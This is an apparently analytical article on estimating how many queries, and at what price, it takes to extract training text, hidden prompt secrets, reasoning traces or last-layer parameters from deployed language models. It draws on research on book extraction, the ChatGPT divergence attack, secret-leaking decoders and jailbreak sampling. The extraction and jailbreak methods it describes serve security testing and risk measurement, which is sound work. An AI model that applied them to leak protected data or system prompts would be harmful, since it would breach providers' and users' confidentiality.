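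However, this divergence is an average over outputs, while the definition that gave 2^(s−k) queries limits every output separately. With an average of 10 bits, the new model could still produce a passage once in 15 responses that the safe model produces once in 2¹⁵⁰. The limits on individual tokens make such a jump harder, but the guarantee for the whole answer doesn't rule it out. The guarantee also covers only one answer at a time, so an attacker can still collect a long text in pieces.

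### Bits leaked per query

If an attacker can combine many responses, it makes sense to ask how much each one reveals. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measure this by the mutual information I between a response and the attacker's target, which is the average number of bits by which the response reduces uncertainty about the target. If f is the chance of failure that the attacker will tolerate, their main result is that an attack needs at least

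log₂(1/f) / I

queries. Doubling the leak halves the minimum, while cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.01% only doubles it.

The formula can't be right for every target. If the secret is a yes or a no and one response reveals it, I is one bit and a single query succeeds every time. For a 1% failure rate, the formula would require seven. For long secrets, the paper also gives a standard result from information theory,

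N ≥ [(1 − f) log₂ K − 1] / I,

where K is the number of equally likely possibilities. At a 1% failure rate, a 128-bit identifier takes at least 126 queries if each response leaks one bit, and at least 32 if each leaks four. The shorter formula gives 7 and 2, which is correct for this secret but far too low to be of much use.

Kaneko and Baldwin then attacked seven models, trying to extract system prompts, recover articles a model had been trained to forget, and obtain harmful answers. Overall, attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw log-probabilities needed about a hundred, and those who saw the model's reasoning needed a few dozen. Lowering the temperature or top-p reduced the information leaked and raised the number of queries needed. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 were used only in the harmful-answer tests, so the extraction results come entirely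 from the other five models, from the OLMo 2 and Llama 4 families.

For attacks that adapted each prompt to earlier responses, the number of queries was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leak. Attacks that only paraphrased a fixed set of prompts didn't follow this pattern. The close fit is partly a result of how the researchers measured the leak. They estimated the information about whether the attack had succeeded, not about the hidden text. When success is rare, there is little uncertainty about whether an attack succeeded, and so little information to measure. A higher success rate therefore raises the measured leak and lowers the number of queries.

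A provider can't use such a measurement to guarantee a minimum number of queries against attacks that nobody has tried. The theorem requires the largest leak over all possible inputs, but the experiments measured the leak only for prompts used in known attacks. The estimation methods also give lower bounds on the information leaked. Both choices tend to make the leak look smaller than it could be, which makes the supposed minimum too high. If known prompts leak 0.1 bits per response, extracting the 128-bit identifier seems to take at least 1,258 queries, but a new prompt that leaks 10 bits per response would reduce that to 13. The estimates are still useful for comparing what a service might disclose.

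A service's cap on response length guarantees a minimum number of queries, whatever prompts the attacker uses. If responses stop at 1,000 tokens, an attacker needs at least 100 of them to extract a 100,000-token novel in full, but a 500-token system prompt fits in one.

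## How is the count estimated when the model is closed and successes are rare?

Without a guarantee, a tester has to measure the query count for a deployed system. Most of these systems return only text, so the tester has to send the same prompt many times and count how often the passage appears. If it appears k times in n independent queries, the estimate of p_z is k/n.

The precision of this estimate depends mainly on k, the number of successes. The relative error is typically about 1/√k, or roughly a third with ten successes and a tenth with a hundred. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an estimate of 0.001 from 10,000 queries, or ten successes. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.00048 to 0.0018 (the paper misprints the upper end), so the expected query count could be anywhere from about 540 to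 2,100. The Clopper–Pearson method used here finds the lowest p_z at which ten or more successes would still happen 2.5% of the time, and the highest at which ten or fewer would.

### What a run of failures establishes

If all n queries fail, k/n is zero, which would make the expected query count infinite. It is more useful to ask how large p_z could be before such a run of failures became surprising. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p_z)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

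p_z = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 failures, a tester can be 95% confident only that p_z is below about 0.003, so an attacker might need as few as 330 queries on average. Supporting a claim of "one in a million" takes about three million failures.

A tester therefore has to send about three times as many queries as the attack is supposed to take. The table uses the earlier example price of $0.0024 per query.

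| Security level | Failures needed | Price of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 3,100 | $7 |
| 20 bits | 3.1 million | $7,500 |
| 40 bits | 3.3 trillion | $7.9 billion |

Sampling can't realistically establish a level of 40 bits for a service that returns only text. Even at 20 bits, or about one in a million, a well-protected passage can fail the test by bad luck. If each query has a one-in-ten-million chance of producing the passage, three million queries still have a 26% chance of producing it at least once. After one success, the tester would need about 4.7 million queries in total to support the 20-bit level.

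Spreading the queries over many passages doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a tester sends 3,000 queries for each of 1,000 passages and none succeeds. The three million failures show that the average p_z is below about one in a million, but the upper limit for any single passage is only one in a thousand. One passage could still be fairly easy to extract, with a p_z near one in a thousand, even if the other 999 never appear.

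### Why averages mislead

Suppose half the passages in a collection have a p_z of 0.1 and the other half have a p_z of 0.00001. Passages in the first half take 10 queries on average, and those in the second half take 100,000. Inverting the average p_z, which is about 0.05, gives 20 queries per passage. Averaging the expected query counts gives about 50,000, and neither result matches the expected count for any passage in the collection.

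The average p_z also gives the wrong forecast for larger budgets:

| Queries per passage | Share extracted | Forecast from the average p_z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 44% | 64% |
| 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 55% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 82% | 100% |

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) points out that this error follows from Jensen's inequality. Each extra query adds less to the chance of success than the one before, so a mix of easy and hard passages always has a lower success rate than a uniform collection with the same average.

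Averaging the expected query counts has a different flaw, because the hardest passages dominate the result. If even one passage has a p_z of zero, as most of the Enron passages did under top-40 sampling, the average is infinite.

It is better to report quantiles, such as the number of queries within which a tenth or half of the passages each have a 50% chance of appearing, together with the whole curve of success rate against number of queries. The curve matters because which of two models looks safer can depend on the number of samples. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to several chat models. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With repeated sampling, Llama looked safer at first, but Qwen looked safer after about 1,000 samples per request. By 10,000 samples, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the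 requests and Qwen to 64%.

### How mixtures produce power laws

When researchers plot such curves for real tasks, they often find a power law, in which the share of tasks still unsolved falls in proportion to k^(−b), where k is now the number of attempts and b is a constant. For any one task, however, the chance of failing every attempt is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) show in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the power law comes from combining tasks with different values of p.

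The simplest case is a collection whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of failing k times is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1).

After 9 attempts, 10% of the tasks remain unsolved, and after 99 attempts, 1%. If every task had a 0.5 probability of success on each attempt, only 0.2% would remain after 9 attempts. The easy tasks are solved early, so the remaining ones are increasingly hard.

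Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the unsolved share eventually falls as k^(−b). Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law in the results implies a tail of very hard tasks with this shape. A smaller b means a thicker tail. Cutting the unsolved share to a tenth takes ten times as many attempts at b = 1 and more than 2,000 times as many at b = 0.3.

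They checked this against data on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests to commercial and open models. On each item, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the averages across items mostly followed power laws. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which complied with every harmful request within the sampling budget. It had no tail of very hard items, and its curve fell faster than a power law.

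None of these data concern extraction, but the success probabilities of book passages range over many orders of magnitude, so similar curves are likely. A flattening curve therefore doesn't show that further attempts would extract nothing new. Under truncated sampling, however, some passages have a probability of exactly zero, and the curve then levels off permanently.

A tester can also use the shape of the mixture to predict results for larger budgets. With 100 queries per passage, the tester can't distinguish among passages whose p_z is well below 1%, but does know how many there are. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution that puts the right share of items in this unmeasurable range, then calculate the success curve from it. On synthetic data, the relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a line to the curve. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*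 (2025) fits the distribution directly to the counts of successes and allows a different number of attempts for each item. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model to predict attack success rates at 1,000 attempts from 100 samples, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

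That is a tenfold extrapolation, and longer extrapolations depend more on the assumed shape. In the example above, 100 queries per passage would almost certainly produce no successes among the hard half. The data would look the same whether those passages had a p_z of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵, but the number of queries needed to extract them would differ by a factor of ten billion.

### Estimating events too rare to sample

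Importance sampling can measure rarer events directly. The tester samples from a different distribution, q, in which the event is more common, and weights each success by p(x)/q(x), the output's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under q. Suppose an output has a probability of one in a million under the original model and 1% under an altered one. In 10,000 samples from the altered model, it appears about 100 times. Each appearance counts as 0.0001, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million queries to get the same number of successes.

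In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared this approach with one they call activation extrapolation. They used small models with one, two or four layers, and the rare event was the model ranking a particular token first on a random input. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method about 65,000 runs, in which ordinary sampling would almost never produce the event.

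The importance-sampling methods searched for inputs that favored the target token. Activation extrapolation uses ordinary inputs, so it doesn't need to find ones that favor the token. It records the model's activations on these inputs, which are the internal numbers from which the model computes its token scores. It then splits each set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of artificial samples that would give the target token the highest score.

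Wu and Hilton's squared errors imply that, on the four-layer model, the better importance-sampling method was typically off by a factor of about 5 and activation extrapolation by a factor of about 9. Guessing the same number for every token would have been off by a factor of about 14. These figures make the methods look more accurate than they are, because Wu and Hilton calibrated the estimates against the true probabilities before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those probabilities in practice.

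Importance sampling fails when the search finds no input that triggers the event, and Parulekar and Liu found that its estimates often fell to zero for the rarest tokens. Activation extrapolation fails when the two parts of the activations aren't independent. It tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, and a larger budget doesn't remove that bias. In a safety test, overestimating is usually less harmful than underestimating. Parulekar and Liu propose an alternative that was less biased overall, but its errors varied more from token to token.

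Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole responses. They altered a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweighted the results. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The method should also work for near-copies of a passage, which have too many acceptable versions to score individually. But it requires the model's weights, so developers can use it and outside testers can't. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method with the same limitation. It samples only from the original model, but uses the model's internal representations to decide which half-written responses to continue.

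An outsider could do something similar on a service that lets callers write the opening of the model's answer. They would measure how often the model produces the first ten tokens of the passage, then supply those ten and measure how often it produces the next ten, repeating this to the end of the passage. Multiplying these frequencies gives an estimate of the probability of the whole passage. If each of five stages succeeds once in 16 queries, that probability is about one in a million. Running 1,000 queries per stage, or 5,000 in total, would estimate it to within about 30%. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error for such requests, so this option is disappearing from the newest models.

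### Forecasting from a small test

A tester who has tried only a few prompts may also want to predict how well the best of many would perform. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) approaches this with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

Researchers estimate the probability p that each prompt in a small test produces the unwanted output, and keep the ten highest values. They convert each value to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the highest probability to expect among a much larger number of prompts. For example, suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. The exponent has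 shrunk in size by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the method assumes that it will shrink by a quarter again with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The highest probability among 100,000 prompts should then be about 1 in 2,400.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with 100 to 1,000 prompts in the test and 10,000 to 90,000 in the simulated deployment. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

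The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average.

Most of these tests used the model's own probabilities for one specific output. In a smaller trial, closer to what an outsider could do, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 responses to each of 10,000 prompts for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They limited this trial to substances for which every one of 100 prompts succeeded less than half the time, because a developer would want to forecast those cases.

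The forecast depends on ten values from one test, so an unusual batch of prompts can shift it considerably. It also assumes that later prompts resemble the earlier ones. That assumption fails if an attacker learns from each failure and writes better prompts, a case Jones and colleagues did not test.

### Estimating the total from repeats

When an attacker will accept any protected passage, the question becomes how much text the model would eventually output. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, tried to answer this for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They found a kind of prompt that made the model drop its chat style and sometimes output training text. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct examples, some of which included personal details. They identified the examples by matching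 runs of at least 50 tokens against nine terabytes of web text.

Each example cost about two cents, but the attackers couldn't choose what they got. The count was too low because the nine terabytes didn't include all of ChatGPT's training data. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 of the outputs and found 150 online, while the automatic check had caught only 70.

One could estimate how much more was there with a method ecologists use to count fish. They catch and mark 1,000 fish, release them, and later catch another 1,000. If 10 of these have marks, the lake probably holds about 100,000 fish. This assumes every fish is equally easy to catch. But a model emits some passages far more often than others, so the same ones keep turning up and the estimate is too low.

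Nasr and colleagues instead used the Good–Turing method, which estimates the chance that the next extracted sequence will be new from how often each earlier one appeared. The simplest version sets this chance equal to the share of all extractions that gave a sequence seen exactly once. More than 93% of the distinct sequences extracted from ChatGPT had appeared only once, so roughly four in five further extractions would have given a new one. Simulating further extractions one at a time with this method gave a total of at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences. These sequences overlap, so the number of separate passages would be smaller.

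The researchers themselves called this "likely an exceptionally poor estimate". On GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, the method needed about 500 million extracted examples to produce a stable estimate, and they had less than a thousandth of that from ChatGPT. They projected 3.6 million sequences from an early GPT-Neo sample, but found more than 30 million after generating 500 times as much text.

They therefore made another projection, which assumed that ChatGPT's yield would grow with further queries as GPT-Neo's had. This put the total in the hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text, at least a hundred times the Good–Turing figure. The 10,000 examples are solid evidence, and 1.5 million is a reasonable minimum, but the gigabyte is closer to an informed guess because it depends on an assumption about a model whose size and training data were secret.

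On August 30, 2023, the researchers told OpenAI about the attack, and they waited 90 days before publishing. Soon afterwards, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever'* reported that ChatGPT had begun to flag such requests as violations of its terms. Flagging made the attack harder to repeat but didn't remove anything from the weights. The peer-reviewed version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), added another attack and described the combined yield as thousands of training examples.

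### Errors that more queries can't fix

These intervals and projections apply only to the attacks the tester tried. Before finding their new prompt, Nasr and colleagues used an older method to generate 50 million tokens from ChatGPT. Only 0.02% of those tokens belonged to copied sequences, less than for any open model they studied. The large sample probably made this estimate quite precise, but the new prompt raised the rate about 150-fold.

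The standard test would have missed most of this text too. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the openings of 1,000 passages it had already emitted, it completed only 3.5% of them exactly. A related model without the chat training completed 75%.

Simply paraphrasing a prompt can make it much more effective. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the most effective paraphrase raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. Extraction may be less sensitive to changes in the prompt, but *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* found that even minor changes extracted different text.

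A provider can also change the system during a test. If it adds a filter halfway through three million failed queries, only the last 1.5 million apply to the current service, and they support a claim that the success rate is at most one in 500,000. Testers can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version of the model, where the provider offers one, and by running a few prompts with known success rates at the beginning and end of the test. If those rates stay stable, that suggests the system hasn't changed, but it doesn't rule out a change that affects only other prompts.

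Finally, queries may not be independent, for instance if the service reuses stored answers to repeated prompts. If 1,000 queries produce only 100 independently generated responses, the rule of three gives an upper limit on p_z of 0.03 instead of 0.003. An outsider who sees only the text may be unable to tell which limit applies.

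## What has it cost to extract text from deployed systems?

Researchers who test a closed system can't see its probabilities, but they do know what they were charged to query it. The most detailed published costs are for extracting books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover thirteen books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 between mid-August and mid-September 2025. Eleven are under copyright in the United States, and the other two, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, are in the public domain. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, so the sample favors successful extraction.

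In the first phase, the researchers gave the model part of the book's opening, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue. This phase succeeded if the answer contained a word-for-word run covering at least 60% of the words they had held back. In the second phase, they kept asking for more until the model refused, the book seemed to end, the service returned an error, or they reached a preset number of requests. They supplied no other text from the book, which makes this attacker more realistic than the one in the standard test.

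Gemini and Grok complied with the first request. Claude and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers made repeated attempts, up to 10,000 per book. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they needed 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1.

The negative control was *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. It failed the first phase on every model, as did *The Duchess War*, one of the thirteen books. Because the control never reached the second phase, it doesn't show how an unseen book would score there. Only the scoring rule can protect against false positives in that phase.

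### Near-verbatim recall

The score, near-verbatim recall, is the share of a book's words that the output reproduces in order and in long, nearly exact blocks. A program first finds the runs of words that the book and the output have in common. It joins runs separated by at most two words and discards anything under 20 words. It then joins the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything under 100. If m is the number of exactly matching words in the surviving blocks and |B| is the length of the book in words,

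recall = m / |B|.

In one passage of *Frankenstein*, the program joined six fragments into a block that spanned 150 words of the book, but it counted only the 141 words that matched. A run of 99 matching words with invented text on both sides would not count, because the minimum is 100 words. That minimum is twenty times the one in the disputed fine-tuning study, so coincidence is a much less plausible explanation for a high score. A low score is harder to interpret, because the rule can miss passages extracted in the wrong order.

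The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Attempts in first phase | Recall | Requests to continue | Cost of continuing | Cost per 1,000 words recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 480 | $119.97 | $1.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 76.8% | 171 | $2.44 | $0.04 |
| Grok 3 | 1 | 70.3% | 52 | $8.16 | $0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 31 | $1.37 | $0.43 |

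The last column is the cost divided by the number of matching words in the paper's appendix. The appendix gives slightly lower recall (92.3% for Claude) than the headline figures. The longest single block was 9,070 words, from Gemini. All of GPT-4.1's text came from the first chapter, after which it refused to continue.

These are some of the best results in the study. In 34 of the 45 combinations of book and model listed in the appendix, the researchers recovered about 10% of the book or less. Claude produced more than 94% of four books, two of them under copyright, but only 2% of *Beloved*. Gemini's second-best result, after *Harry Potter*, was 9.4% of *The Great Gatsby*.

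### What the bills measure

Claude's bill was high because each request to continue also resent the conversation so far, and the provider charged for it again. If the whole text is L tokens long and arrives r tokens at a time, there are L/r requests, and the total input is about

L² / (2r).

Claude produced 117,843 tokens in 480 responses of about 246 tokens each. The formula gives 28 million input tokens, close to the reported 29 million. Because input tokens grow with roughly the square of the text's length, doubling the length roughly quadruples the bill, and the last page costs about twice as much as the average page. Multiplying the number of queries by a fixed price doesn't account for this growth. At the illustrative $0.0024 per query used earlier, 480 queries would cost $1.15.

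The other three bills are harder to interpret. For Grok, the paper reports 24,474 output tokens but a generated text of 72,078 words, which is impossible unless the token count covers only part of the run, so the $8.16 may be too low. For GPT-4.1, it reports 79,825 output tokens but a text of only 4,315 words, so the bill probably includes responses that the researchers didn't use. All the Gemini runs on this book together used about 24 times as many tokens as the single run in the table but cost 70 times as much, and the paper doesn't explain why. The costs per thousand words are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

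Ahmed and colleagues decline to rank the models by how much they memorize or how well they resist extraction. They tuned the settings separately for each model, made repeated attempts on only two of them, and mostly report the run that recovered the most text. Some Grok runs ended early because of server errors.

The attempt counts are also weak evidence about any one book. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a first success on attempt 258 would be consistent with an expected count from about 70 to 10,000. The range for a first success on attempt 5,179 is about 1,400 to 205,000, which overlaps with the first range. GPT-4.1 needed more attempts than Claude for eight of the ten books on which both succeeded, which suggests a real difference. But Claude's count was six for six different books. The researchers probably used the same sequence of attempts each time. If so,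 the books aren't independent tests.

### What a full account would include

An attacker also pays for the books that don't come out. Continuing *Catch-22* on Claude cost $69.25 and recovered 243 words. On Grok, *The Hunger Games* cost $167.76 for 2,344 words, and *The Da Vinci Code* cost $26.44 for none. Including every book in the main experiments changes the cost per thousand words considerably for some models:

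| Model | First Harry Potter book | All books |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $1.58 | $2.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.04 | $0.08 |
| Grok 3 | $0.14 | $6.92 |
| GPT-4.1 | $0.43 | $0.35 |

Someone who already knew which books a model had memorized could avoid most of the failures. Choosing titles at random would probably give worse results than those in the right-hand column, because the researchers picked books they expected to be able to extract.

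Searching for good settings adds to the cost. The researchers tried nine combinations of settings for every book on Gemini and spent $171.26 on the first Harry Potter book alone, compared with $2.44 for the run they report. On GPT-4.1, all the runs for that book cost up to $22.36, including those using a more intensive procedure that supplied the first sentence of every chapter and recovered more text. Across all books and models, the continuation costs in the paper add up to about $2,400. A later attacker could avoid much of this expense by reusing the published settings, but only while the same model remained available.

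The paper describes the first phase as very cheap but gives no dollar figure. GPT-4.1 cost $8 per million output tokens, and responses in this phase could be up to 1,000 tokens long, so output for the 5,179 attempts cost at most about $41. Refusals are usually short, so the actual cost was probably a few dollars, which could still exceed the $1.37 for continuing.

Then the attacker has to find out which parts of the output are genuine. About a fifth of the words Gemini produced for *Harry Potter* didn't count as matches, nor did 60% of those Claude produced for *The Hobbit*. Some of this unmatched text was genuine but repeated or out of order, and some was invented scenes with the right characters and plot. The researchers could tell the difference because they had copies of the books from Books3. An attacker who needs to extract a book has no copy to check against, and could end up with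 a convincing novel that is partly made up.

The published costs cover requests to continue the text and, for Gemini and GPT-4.1, much of the search for settings. They omit the first phase, early exploratory runs, checking, reference copies and the researchers' time. Cooper's estimate of about $140 a book for the fine-tuning study also covers only the charges for training and using the model.

The difficulty and cost of extraction also depend on how the system is accessed. In an informal trial, Ahmed and colleagues recovered the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* through the ChatGPT website, which they couldn't do reliably through the developer interface. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee instead of paying per token, so their limit would be the number of messages the service allows.

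### The price of a secret in the prompt

Costs work differently for text that a developer or user places in a model's prompt, because an attacker can pay once and then target many people. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a random number and told them to keep it secret. All eight refused direct requests for it. The researchers then collected the models' answers to ordinary requests and trained a smaller model, the decoder, to guess the number from those answers.

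They think this works because a model told to protect a number tends to avoid writing it, and this leaves a pattern in the other numbers it writes. Models that avoided the secret more also leaked more. On Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder guessed 64% of digits correctly when the instruction was long and emphatic, but only 5% when it was a single casual line, compared with 10% expected by chance.

Nearly all the cost comes from collecting answers to train the decoder. The attacker collects them from the public service, using made-up secrets, before targeting any victim. The table gives the one-time cost at August 2026 list prices.

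| Length of secret | Queries | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 digits | 4,000 | $54 | $209 | $1.39 |
| 4 digits | 200,000 | $4,994 | $11,441 | $119 |
| 8 digits | 400,000 | $18,146 | $33,374 | $334 |

These prices include attacks that failed. GPT-5.4 nano was the cheapest to attack, but the decoder did no better than chance on it or on Grok 4.1 Fast at four digits or more. Gemini was the most expensive because it generated about eight times as many hidden reasoning tokens as visible ones, and Google bills for both.

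Spending more didn't always recover more secrets. The best decoders recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Opus and Gemini. For four-digit secrets, the 200,000-query method raised the share recovered in full from 44% to 82% on Opus. On Gemini, a simpler method using 10,000 queries recovered 44% and cost $572, while the 200,000-query method recovered 23% and cost $11,441. For eight-digit secrets, the best result on any model was 41% of individual digits recovered.

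The cost per victim can be far lower than the figures in the table. If an attacker used the $4,994 decoder for Opus on 1,000 people with four-digit codes and recovered 82% of them, each recovered code would cost about $6, plus the cost of a few queries to each person's assistant. This assumes that the attacker can get answers from every assistant and knows how long the codes are, and that the assistants' instructions single out the code as secret, as they did in the main experiment. The figures exclude the computing time for training the decoders.

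In a separate experiment, the researchers sent personal assistants specially prepared messages instead of ordinary requests. With two messages, they recovered a complete Social Security number in 52 of 70 trials on Opus and 29 of 70 on Gemini. The cost table doesn't include the work of preparing those messages, so the small number of queries understates the effort.

### Hidden reasoning and the newest models

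*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) reports that researchers also recovered hidden reasoning from the commercial interfaces of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 2026. OpenAI has since added mitigations, but the first, in August, left another route open until October 23, according to *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026). OpenAI paid $6,000 to the security firm that found this second route, which gives some idea of what the company would pay to learn of such a flaw but little idea of what it costs to find one.

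People have also attempted extraction outside research. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an organized effort, which began in early July, to extract its models' reasoning.

In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra. The figures come from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, as summarized in O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026). They are averages, so they don't show how many attempts an attacker who knows the best method would need.

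No one appears to have published a repeat of the 2025 book experiment on a model released in 2026. The procedure would have to change for the newest flagships, because it set the temperature to zero, which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 don't allow. At Claude Fable 5.2's rates, the tokens in the $119.97 run would cost about $237, before any charge for reasoning, but it is unknown whether a newer model would produce the book.

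## How many queries does it take to copy the model itself?

An attacker who wants the model instead of its training text can try to recover its parameters or train another model to imitate it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes these goals as fidelity and accuracy. A high-fidelity copy gives the same output as the original on every valid input, while an accurate copy only has to perform as well in some area. For simple models, algebra gives the exact number of queries needed to recover the parameters. Imitation has no such number, because a copy improves gradually as it learns from more answers.

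### Solving for the parameters

The simplest case goes back to work by Tramèr and others in 2016 on services that returned a confidence score with each prediction. Take a logistic regression with d inputs, such as a model that approves loans. It has one weight for each input and a constant b, and it computes the probability p of approval from

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b.

An attacker who chooses the inputs and sees p knows everything in this equation except the d weights and b. Each query gives one linear equation, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for the d + 1 unknowns. A loan model with 20 inputs takes 21 queries. Setting every input to zero gives b, and setting one input at a time to 1 gives each weight.

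Someone trying to extract a passage might get lucky on the first query, but luck can't reduce the number of queries needed to copy the loan model, because 20 equations can't determine 21 unknowns. If the scores are exact, a 22nd query adds nothing. The number also depends on what the service returns. If the loan model returned only yes or no, each answer would reveal at most one bit. Locating the boundary between approval and refusal to about three decimal places would then take at least 200 queries, and the attacker still couldn't recover the overall scale of the weights.

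### One layer of a language model

Nobody has a way to solve for all the parameters of a large language model. Earlier attacks recovered small, simple networks, but Carlini and colleagues explain that these methods don't work on language models, which are orders of magnitude larger and take tokens as input instead of numbers that an attacker can adjust slightly. The researchers therefore tried to recover only the last layer.

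For any text, a language model computes a list of h numbers, where h is its hidden width. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to produce one score for each token in the vocabulary, so every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same h columns of W. If h were 2, the scores for a third prompt would normally be a weighted sum of the scores for the first two, however large the vocabulary. The original LLaMA models had widths from 4,096 to 8,192, still far smaller than GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

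Now put the score lists from n prompts side by side in a matrix Q. Then

Q = W·H, so rank(Q) ≤ h,

where H contains the n hidden lists and the rank is the number of independent columns. The rank rises by one with each new prompt until it reaches h, and then it stops. Pythia 1.4B has a width of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 score lists, Carlini and colleagues couldn't determine its width, and with slightly more they could.

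Rounding errors make every column look slightly independent, so the researchers estimate the width by looking for a sharp drop in the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes. Their estimate was within one dimension of the true width for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

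Factoring Q also gives the layer itself, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix. The researchers prove that no number of queries would let an attacker who sees only the outputs determine W exactly. The layer is also a small part of the model. In the largest LLaMA model, it has about 262 million parameters (8,192 × 32,000), or 0.4% of the total. The researchers see no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers.

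### From thousands of queries to millions

A count slightly above h assumes that one query returns every token's score, and the researchers knew of no commercial service that allowed this. OpenAI's interface showed log-probabilities for the top five tokens and let callers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, so callers could learn the scores of four tokens relative to a fifth with each query. For a model with a width of 1,024 and a vocabulary of 50,000, recovering the layer takes about 1,024 × 50,000 / 4, or 12.8 million queries. Finding only the width takes roughly 262,000 queries, because it requires scores for just over 1,024 tokens per prompt instead of all 50,000.

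The table gives the published upper limits on queries, with costs at the prices of the time. The researchers didn't carry out the last-layer attack on the GPT-3.5 models, so the figures for those models are estimates.

| OpenAI model | Queries for width | Cost | Queries for last layer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 2 million | $1 | 20 million | $4 |
| babbage | 4 million | $2 | 40 million | $12 |
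| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 40 million | $200 | 400 million | $2,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 40 million | $800 | 400 million | $8,000 |

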